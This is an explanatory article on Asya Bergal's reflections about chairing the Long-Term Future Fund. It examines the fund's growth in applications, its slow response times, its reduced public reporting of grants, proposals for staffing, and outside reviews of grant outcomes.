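# Asya Bergal's reflections on chairing the Long-Term Future Fund

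## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and how did it change under Bergal?

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* is an essay that Asya Bergal posted on 2 August 2023 on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Bergal had chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) since February 2021. It was a pooled charitable fund that made mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly from artificial intelligence. In the essay, she announced that she was stepping down and told donors and applicants how the fund was doing. Overall, she thought the fund had done good and was still doing it. But it had become slow and unreliable as applications multiplied, and it had begun publishing less about the reasons for its grants. She had no particular reason to think the grants had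 got worse. Most of her criticism concerned applicants' and grantees' experience of dealing with the fund.

### How the fund worked

A pooled fund gathers money from many donors and lets a few people with the time and knowledge choose the recipients. An early web page from EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, described three steps for donors in *How it works*: decide how to split a gift among four funds, make a single payment, and let the fund manager find the recipients. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, makes the usual argument for giving this way on its donor page *Effective Altruism Funds: Transformative AI Fund*. It generally prefers to rely on specialists because work on catastrophic risks changes quickly and its results are hard to measure.

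People seeking money from the LTFF filled in an application form, which the fund managers then evaluated. In early 2019, the managers combined independent votes with discussion until they agreed on an allocation, according to *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019). This was formally a recommendation, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which then housed the fund, still had to run its own checks. By 2021 the managers were scoring proposals. Four of the six gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant to John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, according to EA Funds' payout report *May 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (2021). A payout report is a published account of a batch of grants, often with the reasons for each. After a favourable decision, the checks took about a week and payments went out in monthly batches. Jonas Vollmer, then head of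 EA Funds, put the typical gap between decision and payment at three and a half weeks in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021).

In 2023, the LTFF was one of four funds under EA Funds; the others dealt with animal welfare, global health, and the effective altruism movement itself. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. It was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, and a gift to the LTFF was legally a gift to one of those charities. Most of the people who chose the grants had main jobs elsewhere and worked on the fund for between three and ten hours a week.

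Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was separate from this structure but had close ties to it. It was the largest funder in the field, and it employed Bergal from April 2021, two months after she became chair. Nick Beckstead, who managed the LTFF in its early period, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and the plan was for him to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but couldn't through his employer. He explained in CEA's *EA Funds—An update from CEA* that he had found fewer of these than expected, which was one of his reasons for leaving.

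The fund did have a niche, though. Parikh's team recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the announcement of its closure, that few others were making grants in AI safety when it started in 2017. The fund was also unusually willing to pay individuals. Adam Gleave, a fund manager, explained in *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!* (2020), a question session on the forum, that employers avoid risky hires because firing people is bad for morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. People who might or might not turn out to be excellent therefore often go unhired, and a grant for a spell of independent work gives them something to show the next employer. Oliver Habryka, another manager, said that the team lacked the capacity to judge whether a growing organisation deserved $1 million every year, and that three organisations at $500,000 each would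 have used up almost the whole budget.

### Bergal's changes

Bergal joined as a fund manager in June 2020, when Matt Wage chaired a team of five. The fund ran three application rounds a year, drew around 50 applications in each round she could see, and gave away about $450,000 per round. Wage then left while EA Funds was reappointing its teams, and Bergal became chair through that private process, which Vollmer and Sam Deere described in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021). Her regular team consisted of herself, Gleave and Habryka.

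One response was to bring in guest managers, who evaluated applications temporarily and under close supervision. The first three were Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen. The arrangement began as an experiment but was still in use two years later, when Bergal listed five guest managers and four permanent ones in EA Funds' *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (2023).

In June 2021 the fund replaced fixed application rounds with rolling applications, a change that Bergal considered her biggest and believes Gooen first suggested. That spring, *Apply to EA Funds now* (2021) had set a deadline of 7 March, with decisions due by 2 April, and another of 13 June, with decisions due by 9 July. Someone who thought of a project on 8 March would ordinarily have waited four months for an answer, though the managers could speed up time-sensitive cases. After the change, Vollmer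 promised to aim for a decision within 21 days on most applications and 42 days on all of them, and sooner on urgent ones. Grants on offer ranged from $1,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally larger.

Bergal guesses that moving to rolling applications was "a pretty big boost to the fund's impact". Other funders either kept to fixed deadlines or paid for a narrower range of things, so she reasoned that an always-open fund with a broad remit would find projects that nobody else was in a position to support. Josh Jacobson, who had himself received LTFF money, replied to Vollmer's announcement that he knew of people who would have applied but found no round open, and who moved on to work they thought less valuable. His examples fit Bergal's reasoning, but a few remembered cases and a chair's guess don't show how large the effect was. Rolling applications also made the managers' work harder to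 plan, and *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* describes a trial return to rounds, partly to give applicants more predictable answers.

The third change was to make public reporting optional for grantees, which Bergal, Habryka and colleagues recorded in *July 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*.

### How much the fund grew

Bergal compares the calendar year 2020 with the twelve months from March 2022. The last two rows of the table come from dividing her figures.

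| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 211 | 878 |
| Grants funded | 34 | 263 |
| Total value | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Share of applications funded | about 16% | about 30% |
| Mean grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Applications roughly quadrupled, while the number of grants rose almost eightfold. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023), the fund's managers reported about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022, which is close to Bergal's earlier count.

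The ratios in the table do not show on their own that the fund became less demanding, since it may have accepted a larger share of applications because the applications were better. The acceptance rate also depends on which applications are counted. *December 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gave a rate of 54% for the second half of 2021, but this excluded desk rejections, the applications that managers turn down without a full evaluation. Including them would have lowered the rate by an amount that depends on how many hopeless applications happened to arrive.

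The pool of applicants was changing too. EA Funds had cut its minimum grant from $10,000 to $1,000. In the discussion under *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021), Vollmer said that EA Funds had promoted the fund much more heavily and encouraged people with promising projects to apply. A fund manager noted there that individuals were asking for markedly higher salaries. The mean grant also varied more than the table shows. The three payout reports for 2021 cover 79 grantees and about $4.7 million, or roughly $60,000 each. The average therefore rose well above its 2020 level and then fell back, perhaps because later grants included more small ones.

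In a 2021 forum comment, after spending had jumped, Bergal acknowledged that so many changes of personnel might have shifted the fund's standards. But she said she had followed every grant closely and had sometimes asked members of the old team for advice, and she thought the old team would have made much the same decisions on that set of applications. This is decent evidence about one round, but most of the growth came later.

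The later of her two periods also includes the November 2022 bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's largest donors. The FTX Future Fund, which had funded many of the same kinds of project as the LTFF, shut down. The LTFF then received more applications, and each decision mattered more because there was less money elsewhere. The 30% acceptance rate for the whole year therefore combines about eight months of plentiful money with a few of scarcity, and Bergal's totals do not separate them.

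### Her case that the fund did good

Bergal added a section defending the fund's record after learning from feedback on a draft that the essay seemed negative overall, which she had not intended. She kept this section shorter than the criticisms, reasoning that the fund's payout reports and grants database already documented most of its impact. The section presents her own best judgement.

Bergal says the fund was one of the first to give small grants to individuals. She says it was also the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker, open to every sort of project on any day, and that this let it see opportunities that other funders did not.

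She then names the grantees who stand out to her. Robert Miles makes videos about AI safety, and AXRP is Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy are researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. SERI MATS pairs newcomers to that field with mentors. Manifold Markets is a website where users bet play money on future events, and the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the chances of human extinction and similar disasters. Grant sizes varied widely, from $5,280 to Filan in 2021 for technical support to 2022 grants of $200,000 to Manifold's founders and $316,000 to SERI MATS. Bergal was not responsible for all of this funding, since the fund first supported Miles in April 2019, before she joined.

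Bergal evaluated the tournament herself, so it is the case where her own reasoning is on record. Its organisers, Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, could not wait a century to find out who had forecast extinction correctly. They planned instead to split the forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median answer, on the theory that the best way to guess what careful strangers will conclude is to work out the truth. Bergal thought the main benefit would be estimates that outsiders found more credible than the best then available, which she took to be those in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. She thought the organisers knew forecasting well but existential risk less well, so she asked Max Daniel, who chaired another of the EA funds, to check in with them regularly.

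Krueger's $200,000 grant went towards students and computing at a new AI safety group at Cambridge. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, argued that the Center for Human-Compatible AI was the only academic lab in the world with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. He thought the grant barely met the bar for funding if judged only on its expected short-term effects.

Both cases complicate the argument that the LTFF funded opportunities others missed. Another donor paid $372,000 towards the tournament, while the LTFF paid $200,000. The managers thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker in the area, would probably want to support Krueger too, and arranged for up to $120,000 of anything it gave him to go back to the LTFF. Bergal never says that each of her favourites depended on the LTFF, and a fund can add something by moving first. But a grant's success doesn't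 show that only the LTFF would have made it. Seven successes picked by the fund's chair from several hundred grants also give little evidence of how the typical grant fared.

Finally, Bergal says that reading open applications to the fund gave her a sense of what people wanted to work on, and so of what Open Philanthropy, where she also worked, might fund. It also led her to push her team there to look into certain areas sooner, streamline its grantmaking, and move faster.

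## Why did the fund become slow, and what could have fixed it?

### How long applicants waited

Bergal reported that the median wait for an answer was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and that the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. A gap like this usually means that most people got an answer fairly soon and a few waited a very long time. For example, if nine applicants each wait 29 days and a tenth waits 279, the median is 29 and the mean is 54.

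Bergal's two figures cover different periods, so they can't show how bad the long waits were in 2022 and 2023. The 54-day mean may partly reflect earlier years, and Bergal warned that it was very unstable. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang, Parikh and Bergal, 2023), a job advertisement from October 2023, gives better evidence of the long waits. It reports a median of 28 days "with a long tail of much slower replies". Esben Kran, a forum member, asked twice for the full distribution and for separate figures on accepted applications, but got no answer. Quick rejections lower the median, so successful applicants may typically have waited longer than 29 days.

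Vollmer had promised in 2021 to aim for 21 days on most applications, and the fund missed that target. But Abraham Rowe, who had done a lot of fundraising for nonprofits, guessed in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that a two-month reply is faster than about 80% of foundations, and that three to six months is normal. Parikh had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders in the field. Ryan Carey, another forum member, objected that the fund was missing its own published standard of replying within eight weeks, and typically in four. Carey's comparison matters more to applicants, because they can plan for a four-month wait only if they know to expect it, and the fund promised eight weeks and sometimes took far longer.

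### How the delays built up

Bergal thought the basic problem was that the managers had main jobs elsewhere and no formal boss at the fund, which made it hard to count on anyone to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. She named herself as the chief example. She added in a reply that the fund asked managers for at least five hours a week, but in practice they worked less. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, attributed some of the fund's past trouble to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her work there did more good than her day job at Open Philanthropy.

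Rolling applications made this worse. Under fixed rounds, the managers could set aside a busy stretch and work through the applications together. Under rolling applications, each one had its own deadline, and managers with other jobs struggled to find the steady hours needed to keep up. One forum member asked why the fund didn't automate its deadline tracking. Zhang replied in the September 2023 Ask Us Anything that the fund already sent automatic notifications, but that once people ignore a first deadline, later ones become easier to ignore.

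Managers also kept leaving. Gleave, Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan all joined as permanent managers and left during Bergal's time at the fund, and departing managers generally wanted to focus on their other work. Their replacements took up Bergal's time as chair. She found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been at the fund. She had begun writing down the fund's policies to give to new managers.

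The collapse of FTX then added to the workload, and at least one manager was overwhelmed by work on the aftermath. Daniel Eth noticed that borderline decisions took more deliberation because, with less money available, the fund was choosing between better projects. Some applicants were waiting for money as well as for an evaluation. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in the April 2023 payout report that the fund had put about 40% of the grants above its bar on hold until it knew how much it could raise.

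However, FTX's collapse can't explain most of the extra work. The same report gives an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022, and 90 a month in early 2023. The average nearly doubled in 2022, and FTX was solvent until November of that year.

As the workload grew, the managers stopped discussing most applications together. Bergal described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and suspected that the managers enjoyed the work less. By 2023, one person evaluated each application by default, with Bergal as second reader. She also assigned applications and tracked deadlines, so almost every decision went through one part-time person. She had not substantially increased her hours, which she attributed in a footnote to her personal priorities and an agreement with Open Philanthropy about how much time she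 would spend on the fund.

### A worked example of the shortage

The fund did not publish timesheets, but a hypothetical calculation illustrates the size of the problem. If five managers each spent five hours a week all year evaluating applications, they would have 1,300 hours between them. That is about six hours for each of the 211 applications in 2020, but about an hour and a half for each of the 878 that arrived between March 2022 and March 2023. The table repeats the calculation for weekly hours across the managers' usual range.

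| Hours per manager per week | Hours per application, 2020 volume | Hours per application, 2022–23 volume |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 3.0 |

To get back to six hours per application, the fund would have needed about 21 managers at five hours a week.

The real decline was probably less steep, because the team grew too. In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, including guests. If each worked five hours a week, they could have spent about 2.7 hours on each application. Habryka estimated in Ask Us Anything that the team amounted to about 1.5 full-time staff, which gives about 3.5 hours per application. The acceptance rates in Bergal and colleagues' report also imply that managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation, which left more time for the rest. Even so, the time available for each application probably fell by about half.

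The chair's position was much worse. If Bergal had spent five hours a week on second readings and nothing else, she would have had about 18 minutes for each of the 878 applications. Hiring more evaluators would not have changed that, and if they were inexperienced, each application would have needed more of her time.

### What applicants went through

Bergal apologised to applicants, especially for giving them false expectations. The application form had warned that the fund "may or may not" have the capacity to answer urgent requests in time. She thought this was too weak and replaced it with a statement that the fund was low on capacity and advice to apply to other funders too. She still wanted people with urgent projects to apply, since many did get timely answers, and she was pushing her team to prioritise applications that looked especially promising at a glance. This is a sensible use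 of limited time, but it makes other applicants wait longer.

A month later Carey pointed out that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks, which Bergal called "real bad". He wanted the fund to publish its actual response times and to give applicants a new date when the old one passed. Parikh agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations. These steps would not have sped up decisions, but they were easy and would have told people deciding whether to take another job when to expect an answer.

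The harshest public comment came from JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support. In a reply to Caleb Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), he wrote that his experience with EA Funds was "a significant part" of his decision to shut the organisation down. Parikh said he was sorry about Hepburn's negative experience as an applicant, invited him to send feedback, and emailed him. Hepburn gave no details, so it's unclear whether delay was the problem or whether he mainly meant the LTFF. Another forum member, who had dealt with the LTFF several times, wrote under Bergal's essay that Bergal had always been "incredibly helpful and sensible".

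As Zhang understood it, the LTFF's slowness was also a key reason for the founding of a competitor, Manifund. The platform gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion and have no queue to work through.

### More managers, and how expert they should be

Bergal listed three possible remedies. The fund could hire more managers. It could find a full-time chair or share the chair's work among several senior managers. It could also change its system, either by going back to rounds or by becoming a group of regrantors. She planned to spend her remaining months as chair on hiring and leave any restructuring to her successor.

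In August 2023, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) announced a plan to double the fund's staff. They wanted the median response time to be about two weeks and 95% of applicants to hear back within four. In the illustration above, ten managers instead of five would have had three hours per application, still only half the 2020 figure.

Hiring was also hard. Parikh explained that few people get a chance to practise grantmaking, that EA Funds had too few experienced grantmakers to manage new ones, and that good candidates had other valuable work to do. Some also worried that an association with effective altruism would limit their careers. Bergal thought she was part of the problem, because she wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on fund work and so wasn't very good at persuading them to.

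In her reply to Bergal, Kagan argued that the fund should hire managers with more time and less expertise. In her experience, the managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or guidance. This pushed them towards applicants they already knew, and towards individuals rather than new organisations with large budgets, which take much longer to assess. She believed plenty of people could do the job well with more time and support, though she acknowledged that she had never done the hiring.

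Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, reached a similar view from theory. He argued that if the grants near the fund's cut-off are all about equally good, it matters little which ones an evaluator picks, so the fund can use evaluators with less expertise. Parikh disagreed with the premise, saying that grants that look marginal to one manager can look harmful to another, particularly a more experienced one.

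Bergal had already tried lowering the bar for evaluators, and it had added to her work. Weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an application she thought was very good, or missed a reason why a grant might be bad. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. She was confident that less expert managers would make worse grants, but not that this would outweigh the benefit of quicker answers.

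Becker then suggested sorting applications by risk. The fund would train junior managers mainly to spot ways a grant could do harm, and have them rate each application's risk. A senior manager would check any risky grant that a junior wanted to make, while low-risk grants would go through without a second reader. This would have spared the chair a lot of reading. But it depends on junior managers rating the risk correctly, and overlooked drawbacks were among the errors Bergal had seen. Becker was counting on training to fix this, but that would take senior managers' time at the start. The fund could have tested the idea by having juniors rate old applications and comparing their ratings with Bergal's. Nobody from the fund replied to his proposal.

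SoGive, another effective altruism organisation, had tried something like this. Its representative in the discussion, posting as Sanjay, described a grants programme in which junior staff sat in on calls with applicants, wrote up notes and gave opinions. More experienced people reviewed the applications, and SoGive consulted the most senior mainly at key moments. Senior people rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior person wanted to reject. SoGive also gave feedback to every applicant. But Sanjay admitted that the extra steps made it hard to respond quickly, and slow responses were the LTFF's main problem.

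Parikh doubted that the model would scale. By his recollection, SoGive had 26 applicants and gave away about $300,000, while the LTFF had received about 1,000 applications in the previous year. The calls would surely be hard to scale, since SoGive held two rounds of them. His objection is weaker for junior screening, because the fund could add screeners as applications grew. He also reported that the LTFF's own trials of junior managers had gone only moderately well, whereas assistant managers at its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, had generally succeeded. These cases are too few to show whether junior staff would have saved Bergal time.

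The fund also had a principled reason to rely on busy experts. Zhang and Parikh argued that people who spend their days on AI safety research or running organisations judge such work better than full-time grantmakers. A grantmaker may wait years to learn whether a grant was a good idea, or never find out, while a researcher learns much sooner that an approach has failed. Parikh made the same case three years later in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, writing that full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical work and find it hard to build conviction in promising ideas that others overlook. But he accepted that dedicated staff help greatly in getting through large numbers of small grants, which were the LTFF's main business.

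These positions are easier to combine than they seem. Expertise matters most for judging unusual research proposals, and much less for keeping track of deadlines or telling applicants about delays. Jeroen Willems, another forum member, proposed paid managers who could consult a pool of experts, with each expert giving perhaps two hours a week. The fund would have kept the experts' judgement without relying on them to get applications processed on time.

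### A full-time chair or several senior reviewers

A full-time chair would have eased the main bottleneck. In the illustration, someone working 35 hours a week would have had about two hours per application instead of 18 minutes. Kagan supported the idea, and by October the fund did too. In its job advertisement, the fund acknowledged that relying entirely on part-time managers made it less reliable.

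But a full-time chair would have had other work. The advertisement listed strategy, fundraising and management as duties, along with evaluating grants. The working day it imagined included forty minutes on one urgent application and an hour voting on others. By September 2023 Zhang was working nearly full-time for EA Funds, but he said in Ask Us Anything that he was prioritizing fundraising and public communications over quick replies to applicants. A full-time chair would have made the fund faster only if they had prioritized replies.

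The fund could have shared the second readings among several senior managers without creating a new post. In the illustration, three people sharing Bergal's part of the job could have spent nearly an hour on each application. But turnover had left few people with enough experience for the fund to trust their judgement. Of the three regular managers in early 2021, only Bergal and Habryka remained.

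### Rounds or regrantors

Going back to rounds would have let part-time managers plan their work again. Bergal didn't intend to push for this in August 2023. A month later she thought the fund should do it if it failed to hire more full-time staff, especially a chair, within a few months, though the decision was not hers. People whose projects came up at the wrong time would have been worse off. Under the old timetable they could wait up to four months, about twice the 54-day mean that worried Bergal, though they would have known the date. The fund would also have lost some of the opportunities that rolling applications had brought in.

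Regranting was the more radical option. Becker wondered why the LTFF struggled to recruit when Manifund had 16 regrantors and the FTX Future Fund was rumoured to have had 100 to 200. Bergal answered that the jobs were very different, because regrantors choose the grants that excite them and work when they like, whereas LTFF managers have to spend hours every week on whatever comes in. Gleave had left the LTFF and was now a Manifund regrantor.

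People who agree to be regrantors may still make few grants. Chris Leong, a forum member, had heard from someone at Manifund that it was easy to find volunteers and harder to get them to give the money away. Eth suggested asking each regrantor for a deposit, say $2,000 on a budget of $100,000, and returning it once they had granted half the budget. Becker thought the LTFF would have less trouble, because its regrantors would not need to look for projects.

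Bergal thought that if managers could choose what to look at, they would by default miss many of the good applications that came through the form. She still thought this system might be better overall, because managers could sustain it. Applicants who interested a regrantor might have received their money quickly, but no one would have had a duty to answer the rest.

The pressure might also have eased by itself. Bergal hoped that other funders would take over some of the LTFF's work, and Habryka expected things to settle down as the field recovered from FTX. One forum member objected that a surge of eight months to two years gave the fund enough time to adapt. Later figures support that objection. Between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund received 825 applications (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*), or 75 a month, which was fewer than in early 2023 but still more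 than four times the 2020 rate.

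## Did the fund explain its grants well enough, and were they good?

### Fewer reports and unnamed grants

Bergal made two changes that reduced what the fund published. Because managers were short of time, she stopped requiring them to explain their grants in writing, and a public database replaced the detailed payout reports. Each entry gives the recipient, the amount and a short summary of the project, which shows donors where money went but not why a manager thought the project was worth funding. She also let grantees stay out of the public record altogether.

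Bergal had hoped managers would keep publishing write-ups voluntarily. In hindsight she thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her active encouragement, though Zhang wrote a post about what he had learned as a grantmaker. Several people told her they were disappointed. After a report on grants made up to the end of 2021, the next one came out only shortly before her essay in August 2023.

Bergal and Jonas Vollmer announced the rules for opting out of public reports in November 2021, in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, which covered all four EA funds. They wrote that asking for privacy would very rarely hurt the chances of an individual or new organisation, but might slightly hurt those of an established one. If the managers were uncomfortable making a grant privately with EA Funds money, they might ask to pass the application to private donors or another large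 funder.

Bergal gave her reasons in the comments. Several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. An applicant might worry about future employers, for example, or might need money for mental health support and not want that widely known. She wanted the LTFF to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, which it couldn't be if publicity put people off.

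Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the funding that the LTFF recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. Bergal and colleagues put the amount at $1.41 million out of $13.0 million, for 52 grantees, or about $27,000 each. The average grant the fund paid in the same period was about $37,000. The smaller size fits Bergal's expectation that individuals would have the most reason to want privacy.

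### Was it a good trade?

Bergal described both changes as doing less to help other people learn from the fund's reasoning ("contributing to the epistemic commons") in exchange for "making more (good) grants". She had always cared more about the grants, at least for this fund, and still thought the trades were good, though she saw room for disagreement.

Dropping the reports, however, saved more time than letting grantees opt out. If each write-up took an hour, the 34 grants of 2020 would have used less than 3% of the 1,300 hours that five managers could work in a year at five hours a week each, but the 263 grants of 2022–23 would have used about 20%. The opt-out's benefit was that it attracted applicants who would otherwise have stayed away. Bergal did not estimate how many there were, and some of the 52 would presumably have applied anyway.

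In a comment on the 2021 announcement, forum member Devon Fritz proposed a compromise in which the fund could publish the type of grant but not the recipient, for instance by giving the total spent on mental health support in a quarter. Fritz doubted that such grants were the best way to improve the long-term future and thought donors should be able to find out about them. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would agree to it, but she didn't want to publish even a broad category for anyone who objected.

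In April 2022, another forum member asked whether anything had come of this. Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, replied that it referred private grants to private funders, so donors' money wasn't going to projects they could barely see. This is hard to reconcile with the fund's own figures. From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF referred only two grants to other funders, worth about $501,000, and Bergal counted the unreported grants as part of the funding the LTFF itself recommended. Unless private donors paid for most of the unreported grants in some way the figures don't show, about 11% of donors' money went to grants they couldn't look up.

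Parikh also said EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement. Robert Jones, another forum member, pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending funds like these to "most people", who had no way of judging the managers. Zhang agreed that there seemed to be a mismatch in communication.

A commenter on Bergal's 2023 essay took the objection further, arguing that she had left out a third aim, raising money, and that the LTFF was unusually ill-suited to making anonymous grants. Open Philanthropy's main donors can still find out what its anonymous grants paid for, whereas the LTFF's donors knew no more about such grants than anyone else. This seems right, and it means that the fund had to weigh raising money as well as informing the community and making more grants.

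Parikh, answering a different comment, said that the fund was less open than he would like but looked pretty good beside Longview Philanthropy, Effective Giving and Open Philanthropy, all of which advise or fund large donors. He added that they plausibly didn't need to be as open, because they raised less money from the public. That concession weakens the comparison considerably. Michael Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, compared the LTFF with Longview's fund for ordinary donors and found that the LTFF gave less information overall but was more even-handed in what it shared. Townsend worked for Giving What We Can, which had written the Longview reports, so he was criticising his own organisation's work.

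Fritz's totals by category would have taken a few lines per report and answered much of the donors' objection. They would not have replaced the lost explanations, which took real work to write.

### What the managers could see

Bergal's only comment on the quality of the fund's grantmaking was that she had "no particular reason to think" it had declined. As second reader on most applications, she was well placed to notice careless evaluations. But a careful evaluation can still lead to a grant that achieves nothing, and she gave no figures on the grants' results.

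Kagan's account is less reassuring. She said hurried managers favoured applicants they already knew, so the fund easily found effective altruists and members of the overlapping rationalist community but was much less likely to find promising people outside those groups. It was also more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion when considering ambitious new organisations. She thought reliance on personal networks was common among effective altruist organisations but particularly severe at the LTFF. Kagan had left the fund because she lacked time while serving on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. She did not return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

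Bergal and Kagan could both be right. A fund's managers can make good grants to people they know while missing better ones to strangers, and reviewing the grants they made wouldn't reveal this. Relying on acquaintances isn't always a mistake, since a trusted colleague's opinion may be the best evidence a manager can get in an hour and a half. To find out how much the fund missed, someone would have to follow up the applicants it rejected and compare those the managers knew with those they didn't. Kagan's worry also strengthens the case for naming recipients publicly, because outsiders otherwise can't check whether a grant went to a manager's friend.

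### A review of the early grants

The best public evidence on results covers grants made before Bergal joined. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a researcher and active forum member, ran a brief search on Google and two community forums for each recipient from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He then judged whether each project had achieved what the fund hoped for, or something similarly valuable. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

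| Result | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six unclear ones had too, the share would have been 74%. Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than the 48% of grants in his table, though the eleven successes received 41% of the money.

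He published only two of his individual assessments because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken reasonable risks. Robert Miles's $39,000 grant for AI safety videos did better than expected, as his videos' average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow did as well as expected. Its organiser said the money kept the centre open until it could support itself.

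Sempere found the overall success rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little. We can't tell from the table who is right, because it compares each grant with the hopes for that grant, not with other grants. Almost all the good the fund did could have come from a single project, and the table wouldn't show it. The review had other limits. Its short internet searches miss unpublished work, and Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, became a guest manager at the LTFF in 2021, though he had not chosen these grants. The review is also weak evidence about Bergal's period, when the fund had different managers and many times more applicants.

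Sempere found that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed tended to succeed. That supports weighing an applicant's record, which is different from weighing whether a manager knows them.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

In November 2023, as Bergal's time as chair was ending, Giving What We Can published an outside assessment of the fund. Its researchers were deciding which grantmakers to recommend to donors. They asked the LTFF for information, identified the questions most likely to change their decision, invited the fund to comment on them, and investigated until they felt able to justify an answer. They spent about ten researcher-days per organisation on average, much of it on planning and correspondence.

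Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the LTFF. The researchers thought the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room to use more money, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors in this area. They allocated half the budget of their own new catastrophic-risk fund to the LTFF and half to Longview's fund.

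The researchers also wanted the LTFF to respond faster and to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality" of the reasoning it recorded for its grants. Recording this reasoning matters for more than openness, because if a manager doesn't write down what a grant is supposed to achieve, nobody can later check whether it did, including the fund's own staff. The researchers thought both problems arose mainly because the fund struggled to keep up with applications.

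The endorsement was qualified. Townsend thought Longview's processes needed less improvement than the LTFF's, but he couldn't say which fund's grants did more good per dollar. He thought the LTFF was more likely to support projects that would otherwise go unfunded, which supports Bergal's view of its niche. The main reasons given for recommending the LTFF did not include measured results from its past grants.

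Giving What We Can warned that its evaluation had "substantial limitations". Its researchers lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks, saw only some of the relevant information, and worked for a project of Effective Ventures, which was also the LTFF's parent. They had not yet evaluated Founders Pledge's competing fund, so their search for a better alternative was incomplete. The evaluation is decent evidence that the LTFF was a reasonable choice among the few funds open to the public, but only weak evidence about how much good its grants did. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed a new look at the LTFF among Giving What We Can's next priorities, and the fund closed in 2026.

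### The $100,000 video game

In June 2024, a forum member named Nicolae went through the grants database and wrote about one grant in *Review of Past Grants*. Lone Pine Games had received $100,000 in July 2022 to make and market a game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Nicolae could find no trace of the game, and argued that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives and that Miles had already explained the problem in two videos.

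The post loosely attributed the grant to "EA", but the LTFF had made it. The manager who had evaluated it replied, as did a colleague at the fund. The evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and probably wouldn't make it again. But failure was the default outcome for early projects of this kind, and $100,000 would pay a competent software engineer's market salary for only two to five months. A representative of the fund believed that the developer had put in the promised hours, and the representative was reluctant to demand money back when the two sides hadn't agreed in advance what counted as satisfactory progress. Paying in stages might have helped, but setting the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

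One failure is very weak evidence about the quality of a fund that expects many. Suppose that 70% of such projects fail at a well-run fund and 90% fail at a badly run one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would put the chance that the fund is badly run at 56% after seeing one randomly chosen project fail. Nicolae had not chosen at random, so even 56% is too high. A random sample of 50 projects would be far more informative, since a well-run fund would average 35 failures and a badly run one 45.

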